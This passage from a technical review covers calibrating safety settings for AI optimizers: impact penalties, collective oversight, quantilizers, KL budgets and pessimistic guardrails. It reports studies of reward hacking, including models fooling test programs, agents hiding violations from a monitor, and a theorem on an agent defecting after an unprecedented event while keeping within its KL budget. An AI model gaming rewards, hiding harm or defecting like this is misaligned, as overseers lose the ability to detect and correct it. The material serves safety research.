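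The controller fixes how often harm occurs but not where the system takes its risks. Suppose the mail assistant uses these numbers and receives invoices and legal threats in random order. Whenever λ drops below 0.6, the assistant answers the next legal threat, causes a loss and becomes more cautious again. λ therefore stays near 0.6 and rarely falls to 0.4, where the assistant would start paying invoices. The assistant meets its 10% target almost entirely by taking the wrong risks. If it received only invoices for a month, λ would fall far enough for the assistant to pay them. So feedback is better suited to conditions that change slowly than to a mixture of familiar and strange cases.

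The step size, η, is itself a setting. Lekeufack and colleagues used recorded pedestrian movements to simulate a robot crossing a busy plaza. Their controller adjusted how strongly the robot avoided people, with a target distance of two meters. At η = 50, the robot collided with someone because it adapted too slowly. At values from 100 to 1,000, it crossed safely in 16 to 17 seconds. A robot that ignored people crossed in 8.6 seconds but had a collision, and one with a fixed, very cautious setting never arrived. These results come from a single scene.

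### Calibrated collective oversight

Overman and Bayati apply this controller to an impact penalty, in a method they call calibrated collective oversight. At each step:

1. The main agent gives each available action a a score U(a). One of the actions is a baseline a₀, such as deferring to a person.
2. Several overseers, which can be weaker AI models, also score each action. The penalty is the total difference between their scores for that action and for the baseline: Δ(a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|.
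3. The system takes the action with the highest U(a) − λΔ(a) and chooses the baseline in a tie.
4. It observes the loss and updates λ with the formula above.

The penalty has the same form as attainable utility preservation, but with overseers' scores in place of attainable values.

The proof of the guarantee is short. Adding up the updates over T steps gives

average loss = ε + (λ_T − λ₀)/(ηT),

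where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ_T the final one. Let λ̄ be the largest switching weight, above which the system always takes the baseline. If the baseline is harmless, λ can only fall once it reaches λ̄, so it never exceeds λ̄ + η. The average loss is therefore at most

ε + [(λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1]/T.

Nothing in this argument depends on how the situations arise, so the bound holds even if an adversary chooses them.

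Overman and Bayati tested the method on two text adventures from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that records ethical violations such as deception and theft. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 oversaw it. The baseline was the least harmful available action, and the loss counted violations beyond that action's. Each figure is an average over ten runs of 100 steps.

| Setting | *Kendrickstone*: violations | *Kendrickstone*: reward | *Pendragon*: violations | *Pendragon*: reward |
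|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always baseline | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a 15% target cut violations by two-fifths with no apparent loss of reward. In *Pendragon Rising*, the same target reduced reward by about a fifth. Violation rates were close to the targets in both games, which is better than the theorem guarantees for such short runs. With λ̄ = 1, λ₀ = 0 and the experiments' step size of 0.1, the bound for a 5% target after 100 steps would be 16%.

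The experiment tests calibration more than harm detection. Sonnet 4.5 both played the games and labeled the violations, and finding the baseline required labels for every action before the system chose one. A system with that information could refuse any action with more than a chosen number of violations.

In an experiment with 300 software problems, the coding agent's most thorough solution often contained a planted vulnerability. With a 10% target, the agent produced vulnerable code in 9.7% of cases and solved 15.3% of the problems. Without oversight, it produced vulnerable code in 55.0% of cases and solved 29.0% of the problems. The baseline produced vulnerable code in 0% of cases and solved 12.0% of the problems.

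In Overman and Bayati's seasonal gridworld, the agent with the adaptive controller earned a reward of 70, against 62 for the agent with a fixed weight, when both had violation rates of about 22.5%. In sample runs, the adaptive agent harmed fewer animals in summer, when they were plentiful (61 against 88), but more in winter (55 against 19). Overman and Bayati consider the extra winter harm acceptable in exchange for exploring almost twice as many squares. The controller counted only whether a step caused harm, so it treated harming many animals in one step the same as harming one.

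### What the guarantee requires

The controller relies on observed losses. Overman and Bayati prove that random errors in these observations average out over time, and that a delay of up to D steps adds at most D/T to the bound. Systematic errors do not average out, so if a monitor misses half of all violations, a 5% target allows a real rate of about 10%. If an agent learned to hide its violations, the controller would lower λ and give the agent more freedom.

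The baseline has to cause less harm than the target allows. If deferring to a person causes harm 8% of the time because the person is slow to respond, no λ will guarantee a 5% rate. In the MACHIAVELLI games, the baseline was harmless by definition, because the loss ignored any violation that the system couldn't avoid. Lekeufack and colleagues allow for systems that need several steps to become safe, such as a moving vehicle, but this adds to the number of early losses. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024) uses this version for several agents that share a space.

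The guarantee also takes many steps to become useful. With λ̄ = 1, λ₀ = 0, η = 0.1 and a 5% target, a system could cause harm eleven times in a row before λ was high enough to stop it. Starting at λ̄ would avoid this, but λ̄ depends on the scores of actions the system hasn't encountered yet. Designers can instead start with a very large λ, but it falls slowly when the target is low.

Every harmless step lowers λ, so the system becomes less cautious until it causes harm at about the target rate or λ reaches zero. (In the coding experiment, Overman and Bayati kept λ from falling below zero, since a negative weight would reward departures from the baseline.) This makes sense for minor violations that a company can tolerate. For a catastrophe, a target of one in a million would let λ fall slowly until the first catastrophe occurred, and the controller would raise λ only afterward. Overman and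 Bayati say that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and that designers should combine it with monitoring of individual actions.

### Calibrating before the new policy acts

Conformal policy control, from Prinster and colleagues, doesn't have to wait for a new policy to cause harm. It limits the new policy π to

min[π(a), c · π₀(a)],

rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here π₀ is the safe policy, and the cap c limits how much more likely an action can become. For each c, the method reweights the safe policy's records to estimate how much harm the capped policy would cause. It starts with the smallest c and raises it until the estimate exceeds the user's tolerance. It can repeat this after each round of training, so the cap changes as records accumulate.

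In one test, a small language model proposed sequences for a synthetic problem modeled on protein design. Without a cap, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the problem's rules. Moderate caps slightly improved the best results, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

The estimate treats the next action as if it caused the greatest possible loss, which limits how far the new policy can move from the safe one. With 1,000 records from the safe policy and a tolerance of 1%, the new policy can make no action more than about 10 times as likely as it is under the safe policy, even if none of the records contains any harm. With a tolerance of one in a million, the method would require about a million harmless records before it allowed any departure from the safe policy. Like the conformal method of Kiyani and colleagues, this one guarantees its result only on average over all situations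 and assumes that the mix of situations stays the same.

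## Whether a fixed setting stays safe as the optimizer gets stronger

Designers may calibrate a setting on one system and then keep it for a more capable successor. The successor may identify more actions, predict more of their consequences or train for longer, while the proxy objective and base policy stay the same. Whether the old setting is still safe depends on the method.

### Impact weights

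An agent abandons the baseline action when it knows of another action that gains more reward per unit of penalty than the penalty weight λ. A stronger optimizer knows of more actions, and extra actions can raise the λ needed to keep the agent at the baseline but never lower it. A λ that kept a weaker agent idle may therefore not restrain a stronger one.

In the original three-action example, an agent with λ = 0.5 takes the modest action, which scores 0.1 after the penalty. Suppose its successor discovers a plan with a reward of 4 and a penalty of 6. At the same λ, that plan scores 1, so the successor adopts it. Raising λ no longer makes the successor choose the modest action, because the new plan scores higher until λ is so high that the successor would choose neither.

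A cap on the proxy objective limits measured impact, however capable the agent is. If no action can gain more than B over the baseline, the agent never takes an action with a penalty above B/λ, which is 2 when B = 1 and λ = 0.5. But a stronger optimizer may find harmful actions with very small penalties. If it finds one with a penalty of 0.1, the λ needed to rule out every harmful action rises from the earlier one-third to 10.

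A more capable agent can also behave more safely. At λ = 0.1, the original agent acts recklessly and scores 0.7. A successor that found a plan with a reward of 0.9 and a penalty of 0.5 would prefer that plan. If the agent calculates the penalty itself, looking further ahead can improve the penalty too. In Turner and colleagues' off-switch test, an agent that looked nine steps ahead left the switch alone, but the same penalty weight failed to stop an agent that looked only one step ahead.

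### Quantile sizes

The 1/q bound doesn't depend on how strong the optimizer is. For the chatbot whose base policy gives dangerous advice in one reply in 20,000, q = 0.05 still limits the rate to one in 1,000, even if a stronger optimizer finds that all the dangerous replies score well.

The bound stays stable as the optimizer gets stronger because a quantilizer makes little use of the extra skill. In the example with evenly spread rewards, a 0.1-quantilizer can't average a reward above 0.95, however well it ranks its options.

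The base policy and its hidden cost have to stay the same, though, and developers who upgrade an optimizer often upgrade the base model as well. If the new base model gives dangerous advice in one reply in 2,000, the limit becomes one in 100. The hidden cost can also rise while the base policy stays the same. For example, a base policy modeled on software engineers sometimes launches optimization programs, which become more dangerous as they improve. Gillen's rule, which sets q according to the proxy's measured accuracy, would need new measurements after either change.

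Best-of-n sampling lacks this stability if designers let n grow with the available computing power. Ten times as many samples allow ten times as much expected harm. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* adds a second number, M, which sets how far the system may depart from the base policy separately from the number of samples. The system behaves much like ordinary best-of-n until the number of samples reaches about M. After that, more samples only bring it closer to a fixed policy, so its performance doesn't fall. Huang and colleagues describe their pessimistic sampling method, which has the same property, as "scaling-monotonic".

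### KL budgets and coefficients

A KL budget also holds at any level of skill, but a weak optimizer may never find the worst policy that the budget permits. With a budget of 10 nats, that policy could use a trick in 52% of its replies that the base policy uses in one reply in a billion. If training samples a million replies from something close to the base policy, the trick has only a 0.1% chance of appearing. If it samples a billion replies under the same budget, the chance is 63%.

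With a fixed KL coefficient β, the optimal policy stays the same as the optimizer gets stronger, but training gets closer to it. Some of the caution that designers attribute to β may therefore come from unfinished training. Developers who drop the penalty or keep resetting the base policy lose this fixed endpoint.

### Pessimism and the winner's curse

Suppose every option is worth 0.5, and a system estimates each option's value with independent, normally distributed errors that have mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. On average, the highest estimate among 100 options is about 2.5 standard deviations too high, so that option appears to be worth 0.75. Among 10,000 options, the highest estimate is about 3.9 standard deviations too high, so that option appears to be worth 0.89. This effect is called the *winner's curse*. The option with the highest estimate tends to be one the system has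 overestimated, and the average overestimate grows with the number of options it searches.

A pessimist with a fixed multiplier of κ = 3 subtracts 0.3 from each estimate. It values the winner of the small search at 0.45, below its true value, and the winner of the large search at 0.59, above its true value.

Overrating an option does no harm if all the options are equally good, but it does if it makes the system pass over a better one. Suppose one familiar option is known to be worth 0.55. A system that considers 100 uncertain options wrongly prefers one of them about 2% of the time, and a system that considers 10,000 does so 90% of the time.

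With normal errors, the multiplier doesn't have to grow much. The winner among a million options is overrated by about 4.9 standard errors, so κ = 5 would cover the average case. But to set κ this way, designers have to know how many options the system effectively compares, and it is hard to count the policies that a neural network passes over during training. The multiplier also has to grow much more if errors are heavy-tailed. If the probability of an error larger than t falls as 1/t³, searching 100 times as many options makes the largest error about 4.6 times as large, compared with 1.5 times for normal errors in this example.

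Some forms of pessimism, such as Jin and colleagues' method, avoid the problem by using bounds that hold for all options at once. If the bounds cover everything the agent can choose, searching harder won't turn up an option whose true value falls outside them. Such bounds have to be wider than bounds for a single option, which is part of why experimenters shrink them.

### A base policy that only predicts people

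The analysis so far has treated the base policy as trustworthy. But a language model's base policy is usually a prediction of what people would write, and a policy can stay close to that prediction without staying close to what people would actually write. Suppose a human demonstrator never gives a certain command, but an imitator, unable to rule it out, gives it with a probability of one in 1,000. The demonstrator's KL divergence from the imitator is only about 0.001 nats. A new policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the demonstrator.

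Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, prove that a capable optimizer could exploit this gap. Their imitator is an ideal Bayesian predictor that considers every way of acting that a computer program could generate, and gives each program a lower initial probability the longer it is. The agent has watched trusted people act for some time and now acts for itself. The theorem concerns any event E that has never happened before. Once E happens, some policy has an expected proxy reward as close to the maximum as anyone likes, by the agent's own predictions, while its KL divergence from the imitator over the rest of its life is less than

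[d + K(U) + K(E) + K(N)] · ln 2.

Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes something, U is the proxy objective, and N is a number that tells the program how much reward to aim for. The constant d is the length of some general-purpose code for planning and prediction. (The paper divides by the logarithm of 2 where its proof supports multiplying, which gives a looser limit but doesn't affect the argument.)

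The proof pairs each program in the imitator's collection with a twin that acts identically until E happens and then pursues U almost optimally. The twin needs extra code to recognize E, calculate U and plan. If that code takes Δ bits, the twin's initial probability is at least 1/2^Δ times the original's. The two make the same predictions until E, so data from before E can't change this ratio. Cohen and Hutter's "doom" models depend on the same fact.

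When E happens, the imitator assigns the twins a combined probability of at least 1/2^Δ. It must therefore give at least that much probability to someone suddenly starting to maximize U, even if the people it watched would never do so. An agent that makes the switch incurs a one-time KL divergence of at most Δ · ln 2 nats, and then maximizes reward indefinitely.

The agent can also wait before departing from human behavior. KL divergence adds up over time, so a policy that imitates people perfectly until some simple, unprecedented event happens still has its whole KL budget afterward. More training data hardly delays this opportunity, because there is always another simple event that hasn't happened yet, such as the clock reaching a large round number. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that goes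 to infinity.

#### Silence in the Mixtral experiment

To test whether real language models behave at all like this, the researchers trained an agent to play a teacher in a chat. Mixtral 8x7B, an openly released language model, wrote the student's lines and served as the agent's base policy. The reward was a small sentiment classifier's score for how positive the student's replies were. Each conversation had 256 tokens and a fixed total budget of 10 or 20 nats.

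They first tried an ordinary penalty for each token. Either the agent found a rewarding strategy and the penalty no longer restrained it, or the penalty was so strong that the agent learned nothing. They then switched to an architecture that enforces the total budget.

The agents with 20 nats learned to say nothing. When the teacher was silent, the student was too, and the classifier scored this as neutral, for a steady reward of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few empty messages. After that, Mixtral gave continued silence a high probability, so staying silent added almost no further divergence. The agents also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. The agents with 10 nats did this only partly, although they used most of their KL budget in the attempt. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the untrained base model above the 20-nat agents 89%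 of the time and above the 10-nat agents 85% of the time.

A policy within 10 nats of a model could be one that the model follows about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly answer remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agents were further from people than their budget suggests. Doubling the length of the conversations on the same budget made silence more common for the 20-nat agents but barely changed how common it was for the others. The paper therefore advises developers to watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

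#### How far the theorem reaches

The experiment supports the argument's claim that imitators overestimate simple behavior. It doesn't test whether nearly optimal policies are simple in general, since silence would be simple whatever the reward was. It also doesn't vary the optimizer's strength. The team discarded one 10-nat agent that earned much less reward than the others.

The theorem relies on stronger idealizations. No computer can run the ideal imitator, and nobody has shown how much probability a trained network assigns to a person suddenly becoming an expert maximizer. Cohen and colleagues reply that the ideal imitator represents extremely careful, open-minded reasoning, so a problem with it is a warning about systems that get closer to it. The theorem also shows only that a bad policy exists. An optimizer has to be good enough to find that policy, so a budget that has worked so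 far may fail with a stronger optimizer.

The size of the constant d matters too. Cohen and colleagues call it small, but code for planning and Bayesian prediction could easily take hundreds of bits. If the total is 300 bits, the bound is 208 nats. A total budget of 10 nats might then still exclude the switch, and the theorem wouldn't rule that out. Over a million actions, though, 208 nats is only 0.0002 nats per action, far less than most designers would notice. The result is therefore most worrying for long-lived agents whose limits are set per action.

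The paper also considers limiting total variation distance, which adds up the differences in probability between two policies. Under that limit, the only actions that become more likely are ones that maximize the proxy, even when the base policy imitates people perfectly. A KL limit at least rules out actions the base policy would never take, so the paper doesn't conclude that designers should choose another measure of distance.

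#### A pessimistic base policy

The proposed remedy changes the base policy instead. The imitator keeps a set of its most probable models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. Suppose one model assigns 90% to a frank reply and 10% to flattery, while another assigns 60% and 40%. The pessimistic imitator then gives a frank reply 60% of the time, flatters 10% of the time, and asks a person for help the remaining 30%.

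If the set contains the true model of the demonstrator, the imitator is never more likely than the demonstrator to take a given action. Any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is therefore within the same budget of the demonstrator. Such a policy never does anything the demonstrator never does, however strong the optimizer is.

To keep the true model in the set with probability 1 − δ, designers have to choose a threshold α smaller than δ times the true model's initial probability. The set then includes every model whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all more probable ones. Nobody can measure the true model's initial probability, which was also the obstacle to calibrating Cohen and Hutter's agent. The imitator may also ask for help often at first, although the probability of asking goes to zero over time. Cohen and colleagues know of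 no practical way to build such an imitator. They suggest that an ensemble of models might be a step toward one, but they are reluctant to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible.

### Capability sweeps under a faulty reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran the first systematic tests of how agents' capability affects their exploitation of a faulty reward. They trained agents on nine faulty rewards in four simulated environments and varied the agents' parameter counts by factors of 100 to 10,000. For five of the nine rewards, more capable agents earned less true reward, and for four of those five the drop was sudden.

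In one simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a highway. The designers wanted short commutes, but the proxy reward was average speed. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed other drivers slightly. Agents with networks above a certain size parked the car on the ramp, which kept highway traffic moving quickly but left the passengers stuck. Increasing capability in other ways had similar effects. In an Atari game, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Giving the agent finer control of the car lowered the true reward while the proxy stayed about the same.

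Greater capability didn't always make results worse. When the proxy in the Atari game rewarded surviving without shooting, larger networks flew better and also scored more points, the true objective.

These agents had no base policy to stay close to, so the study doesn't directly test a conservatism setting. But Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by measuring how far their actions were from those of a smaller, trusted agent. Every detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task. This is a reason to doubt that this distance reliably reveals a sudden change in strategy.

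#### Recent tests at a fixed setting

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest recent comparison across model sizes. The researchers trained models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions, always with a KL coefficient of 0.01. GPT-4o-mini, a fairly weak judge, checked each answer against a list of criteria. At regular intervals, the researchers measured what share of the criteria newly credited by the judge were unanimously rejected by three stronger models. The share started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points at every size. Larger models gave better answers overall, but the same coefficient was no more or less effective at preventing reward hacking in them.

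The judge's quality mattered much more. With a stronger judge, the share for the 7-billion-parameter model stayed between 15% and 21% throughout training.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found that size did matter when writing models were trained using DPO on fresh pairs of stories with β = 0.02. When a 4-billion-parameter judge reasoned before giving its verdict, the two smallest writing models were still near their best when training ended after about 460 steps. The 4-billion-parameter writing model peaked around step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter model around step 130. The largest model reached the highest peak, so a developer would have benefited from using it if they had stopped training in time. When the judge gave its verdict without reasoning, larger models did better. Another language model, trained on Reddit votes, scored the quality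 of the stories, and Raychev and colleagues don't treat its scores as a measure of human opinion.

Two other studies kept the faulty reward the same across sizes and got opposite results:

| Study | Task | Rate of reward hacking, smallest to largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* | Programming, with tests that a trick can fool | 8% (1.5B), 48% (7B), 65% (14B) |
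| Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* | Answering or refusing questions about images, with a reward that favors refusal | 42.6% (2B), 33.2% (4B), 19.1% (8B), 18.3% (32B) |

A likely explanation is that one shortcut is harder than the other. Fooling a test program takes some skill, such as writing an object that tests as equal to anything it is compared with. Any model can refuse a question, and a stronger one has less need to. Even so, the 32-billion-parameter model in the second study gave worse answers after reinforcement learning than before it in 54.9% of comparisons.

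Tests of released models also give mixed results. *SpecBench* (2026) found that stronger coding agents had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests, but none eliminated the gap. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that cheating generally fell as models solved more problems, but warned that the cheating might just have moved to harder tasks. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) found that weaker models took shortcuts more often when stuck on a science problem, but stronger models' shortcuts more often produced an answer that counted as correct. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of capability, because developers change the training data, rewards and restraints from one model to the next.

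What a model has already learned can also affect how long a setting remains safe. Beigi and colleagues took a 14-billion-parameter model that was cheating on about 40% of programming tasks and trained it for 80 steps with an accurate reward, which reduced cheating to 3%. When they restored the faulty reward, the model was cheating on a quarter of tasks again after 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

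## Choosing a setting when the true objective and catastrophes cannot be observed

Designers can calibrate a caution setting only against harm that shows up in their data, and a catastrophe may be too rare to appear there. The same data can then fit both a world where the best setting is strong caution and one where it is weak caution.

### Two worlds with the same records

Suppose an AI schedules maintenance for an electricity grid, and its base policy imitates the grid's engineers. Ordinary schedules make up 99% of the engineers' schedules and have a proxy reward of 0.5. The other 1% are lean schedules, in which crews inspect fewer lines. These cost less and have a proxy reward of 1. The designers have records of 10,000 schedules, including 100 lean ones, and no blackout followed any of the 10,000.

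In the safe world, lean schedules never cause blackouts and the proxy matches the true objective. In the risky world, each lean schedule has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a blackout that loses 2,000 points, so its true expected value is 1 − 2 = −1. It is hard to tell the worlds apart from the records, because even in the risky world 100 lean schedules would pass without a blackout 90% of the time.

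| Setting | Share of lean schedules | True reward, safe world | True reward, risky world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 100% | 1.000 | −1.000 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 60% | 0.800 | −0.400 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.04 | 25% | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 1.6% | 0.508 | 0.475 |
| Quantilizer, q = 1 | 1% | 0.505 | 0.485 |

The best setting in the table for one world is the worst for the other, and pessimism doesn't solve this problem. If a pessimist assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, its lower bound for lean schedules is 0.86 at δ = 0.05, and it chooses them in both worlds. If it allows for losses of 2,000, it rejects lean schedules in both. A controller that becomes more cautious after each loss could identify the risky world only by causing a blackout.

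The designers would need about 3,000 lean schedules without a blackout, which means about 300,000 records in all, to shift the odds toward the safe world by a factor of 20. If the blackout were 1,000 times rarer and 1,000 times worse, the decision would not change, but the same shift in the odds would take 300 million records.

### How far clean tests go

If an event has probability p in each trial, the probability that it never occurs in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about −ln(0.05)/n, or 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons who report no complications in n cases use 3/n as the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the probability of a complication, as long as n is above 30. So a hundred operations without a death are compatible with a death rate of up to 3%.

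A quantilizer makes the requirement stricter. With q = 0.01, the 1/q bound guarantees a catastrophe rate below one in 10,000 only if the base policy's rate is below one in a million. Establishing that rate takes about 3 million trials without a catastrophe, which would take a person 25 years at one decision a minute, eight hours a day, 250 days a year. A single catastrophe would raise the number of trials needed to about 4.7 million.

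One in 10,000 is also a loose target, since a system that took a million actions at that rate would cause 100 catastrophes. Keeping the chance of any catastrophe in a million actions below 1% would require about 30 billion trials of the base policy without a catastrophe.

Testing the quantilizer directly would take only 30,000 trials, but those trials would cause three catastrophes on average if its real rate were one in 10,000. The 3 million trials of the base policy would also cause three on average if its real rate were one in a million. Any test long enough to rule out a given rate of catastrophe will probably cause at least one if that is the real rate. The advantage of testing the base policy is that people may already be taking its actions.

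Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* describes the same limit for systems such as flight control. A failure probability of one in a billion for a 10-hour flight means one failure in about 10 billion hours. Observing one failure would take over a million years with a single copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Faster testing helps only some systems. If a system receives one input a day and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, the wait with a single copy falls to 1.3 years. But the testers must also determine whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing it.

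These calculations assume independent trials. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, drop that assumption and find that a clean record can justify less confidence than a record with a few failures. One possible reason is that testers would also see a long clean run if all their tests were nearly alike. They also find that testing is futile for assessors who start with too little confidence, because even favorable results eventually lower their confidence.

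Strong prior confidence can cut the required testing to a feasible amount, according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide to arguing that systems such as driverless cars are safe. The guide still calls for some road testing of every new software version. AI developers who often replace their base policy face the same problem of repeated testing, since a clean record for one model is only indirect evidence about the next.

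### What each method must be told

The guarantees discussed in earlier sections each depend on different facts about the world.

| Method | What designers must know | What that means for the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Impact penalty | The largest reward gain from any harmful action, and the smallest impact the penalty measures for one | The gain is 0.5, but the penalty may not register a small risk of a blackout |
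| KL penalty or budget | How often the base policy causes harm, and how large the proxy's rare errors can be | Whether the proxy overrates lean schedules by 0 or 2 points |
| Quantilization | The base policy's expected hidden cost, Carey's k | Whether k is 0 or 0.02 |
| Pessimism | A class of models that contains the true one | Whether the class includes the risky world |

Quantilization needs the least information, because k is a single average over behavior that designers can already observe. But a clean record only puts an upper bound on how often a catastrophe happens, and designers have to supply its cost. In the grid example, 10,000 clean records and a cost of 2,000 give an upper bound on k of 0.6, which is 30 times its real value in the risky world. With a k that large, the best guarantee comes from q = 1, so the AI would do no better than the engineers even in the safe world.

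### Substitutes for observation

**A simulated true objective.** In the overoptimization experiments, a large reward model replaced human judgment. Designers who calibrate a setting this way assume that the simulated objective penalizes everything they would object to. For example, a grid simulator that omitted worn-out transformers would give lean schedules a perfect score in both worlds. Such experiments can still show which methods work better under a given kind of error, but a setting chosen in simulation carries over only if the real errors are similar.

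*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses an assumed limit on the proxy's error to decide when to stop training. The paper represents each policy by how much time it spends taking each action in each state. A reward function is then a direction in the space of policies, and the angle between two directions measures how much the reward functions disagree. When the angle is 0°, the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. The designers supply θ, an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true objective.

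At first, training can move the policy straight in the proxy's direction. Later the policy reaches a boundary, because no probability can fall below zero, and further steps have to go off at an angle. If a step is at an angle φ to the proxy, the proxy reward rises at cos φ times its maximum rate. The true objective could be as far as φ + θ from the step, and if that sum exceeds 90°, the step might make things worse. This happens when cos φ < sin θ, so the rule is to stop once the proxy gain per unit of movement falls below sin θ times its maximum. For θ = 30°, that means stopping when the rate of gain has fallen by half. (The paper's pseudocode has the inequality reversed, but its formal statement is correct.)

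If the rate of gain only falls during training, this stopping point has the best worst-case true reward of any point in the run. In about 30,000 tests on small simulated tasks, the true reward peaked and then fell 19.3% of the time when training ran without the rule. The rule prevented every decline but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

The method uses an assumed θ instead of measuring the true objective. If θ is too large, training stops earlier than necessary, and if it is too small, the result can be as bad as having no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgments of the true reward, but experts can't judge harms they never see. In the grid example, the angle is 0° in the safe world and 180° in the risky one, because the schedules rank in opposite orders in the two worlds.

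A single angle also describes the risk of rare disasters poorly. Suppose a proxy scores 100 equally important outcomes correctly but omits a disaster 1,000 times as important as any of them. Its angle to the true objective is about 89°, and if θ were set that large, the rule would stop training almost immediately.

**Near misses.** Designers can also look for milder or less likely versions of the harm. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) does this for harmful answers from language models. Even when a model refuses a request, it assigns some small probability p to a harmful reply. The researchers measure p for each test request and use the ten largest values to predict p for the worst request among many more. They assume that −ln p for the worst request shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

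For example, suppose the top 1% of requests have a p of at least e⁻¹⁶, about one in 9 million, and the top 0.1% have a p of at least e⁻⁸, about one in 3,000. The exponent has halved, and the method assumes it will halve again with each tenfold increase in the number of requests. It therefore predicts a p of e⁻⁴, or 1.8%, for the worst of 10,000 requests and e⁻², or 14%, for the worst of 100,000. A test of 1,000 requests might lead to this forecast even if it produced no harmful replies.

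Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. Across all their tests of the worst request, they underestimated the risk 34% of the time.

This method assumes that the test requests come from the same source as later ones, that designers can recognize the harmful behavior, and that the trend continues beyond the data. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also reports reliable forecasts for unseen requests, but it randomly split 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests between the tested and unseen sets. Most of the unseen requests were therefore rewordings of tested ones.

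Traffic engineers estimate crash risk from near misses in a similar way. Salah, Li and Wang (2026) conclude in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* that no single measure works for every kind of conflict. The simplest version of time to collision suits one car following another, while crossing traffic needs a different measure. On the grid, overloaded lines might be a good warning of blackouts caused by heavy demand but no warning of those caused by a software fault.

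**Cautious Bayesian bounds.** Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guardrail that blocks an action if any theory of the world that remains plausible gives it a probability of harm above a chosen limit. The guardrail selects these theories with the pessimistic imitator's threshold α. If α is again below δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never underestimates the real probability of harm.

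Suppose the grid's designers initially give the risky world a probability of 10%, which falls to 9.1% after the 10,000 clean records. With α = 0.05, the guardrail still includes the risky world and blocks lean schedules if the limit on harm is one in 10,000. With α = 0.1, it drops the risky world and allows them. For the 95% guarantee to hold if the risky world is real, α must be below 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. The prior takes the place of the missing observations. If the designers had never thought of the risky world and gave it no probability, the guardrail would exclude it at any α.

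Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a game with ten options whose rewards depended on a hidden code. A reward above a certain level counted as an explosion and ended the game, so pursuing reward conflicted with safety. With α near 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, and both explosions and rewards were low. With α near 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were common. With α between these extremes, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over all the theories. Even a guardrail given the true theory allowed frequent explosions when the limit on harm was 10% per step, because a 10% risk at each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance of an explosion.

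The paper also describes a case that no amount of data could resolve. One theory predicts when harm happens, and another predicts when the system's records will show harm. As with Cohen and Hutter's "doom" models, the two make the same predictions until something goes wrong, here with the recording. If α is small enough, the guardrail keeps both theories. It can then block tampering with the records before it happens, if the first theory also counts tampering as harm.

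Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that hides dangers apparent from the data and the prior. They measure safety against the beliefs that those two inputs justify, and their theory again takes the safety threshold as given. Their theorems do not settle whether the data contain enough information to recognize the real hazards, which they call "a separate, credible question". On the grid, an honest predictor would give the risky world a probability of 9.1% even if that world were the real one.

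### Is the final choice a value judgment?

If the risky world has probability p, lean schedules give a higher expected reward when 1 − 2p > 0.5, which means p is below 25%. That threshold depends on how bad a blackout is. If a blackout subtracted 20,000 points instead of 2,000, the threshold would be 2.5%.

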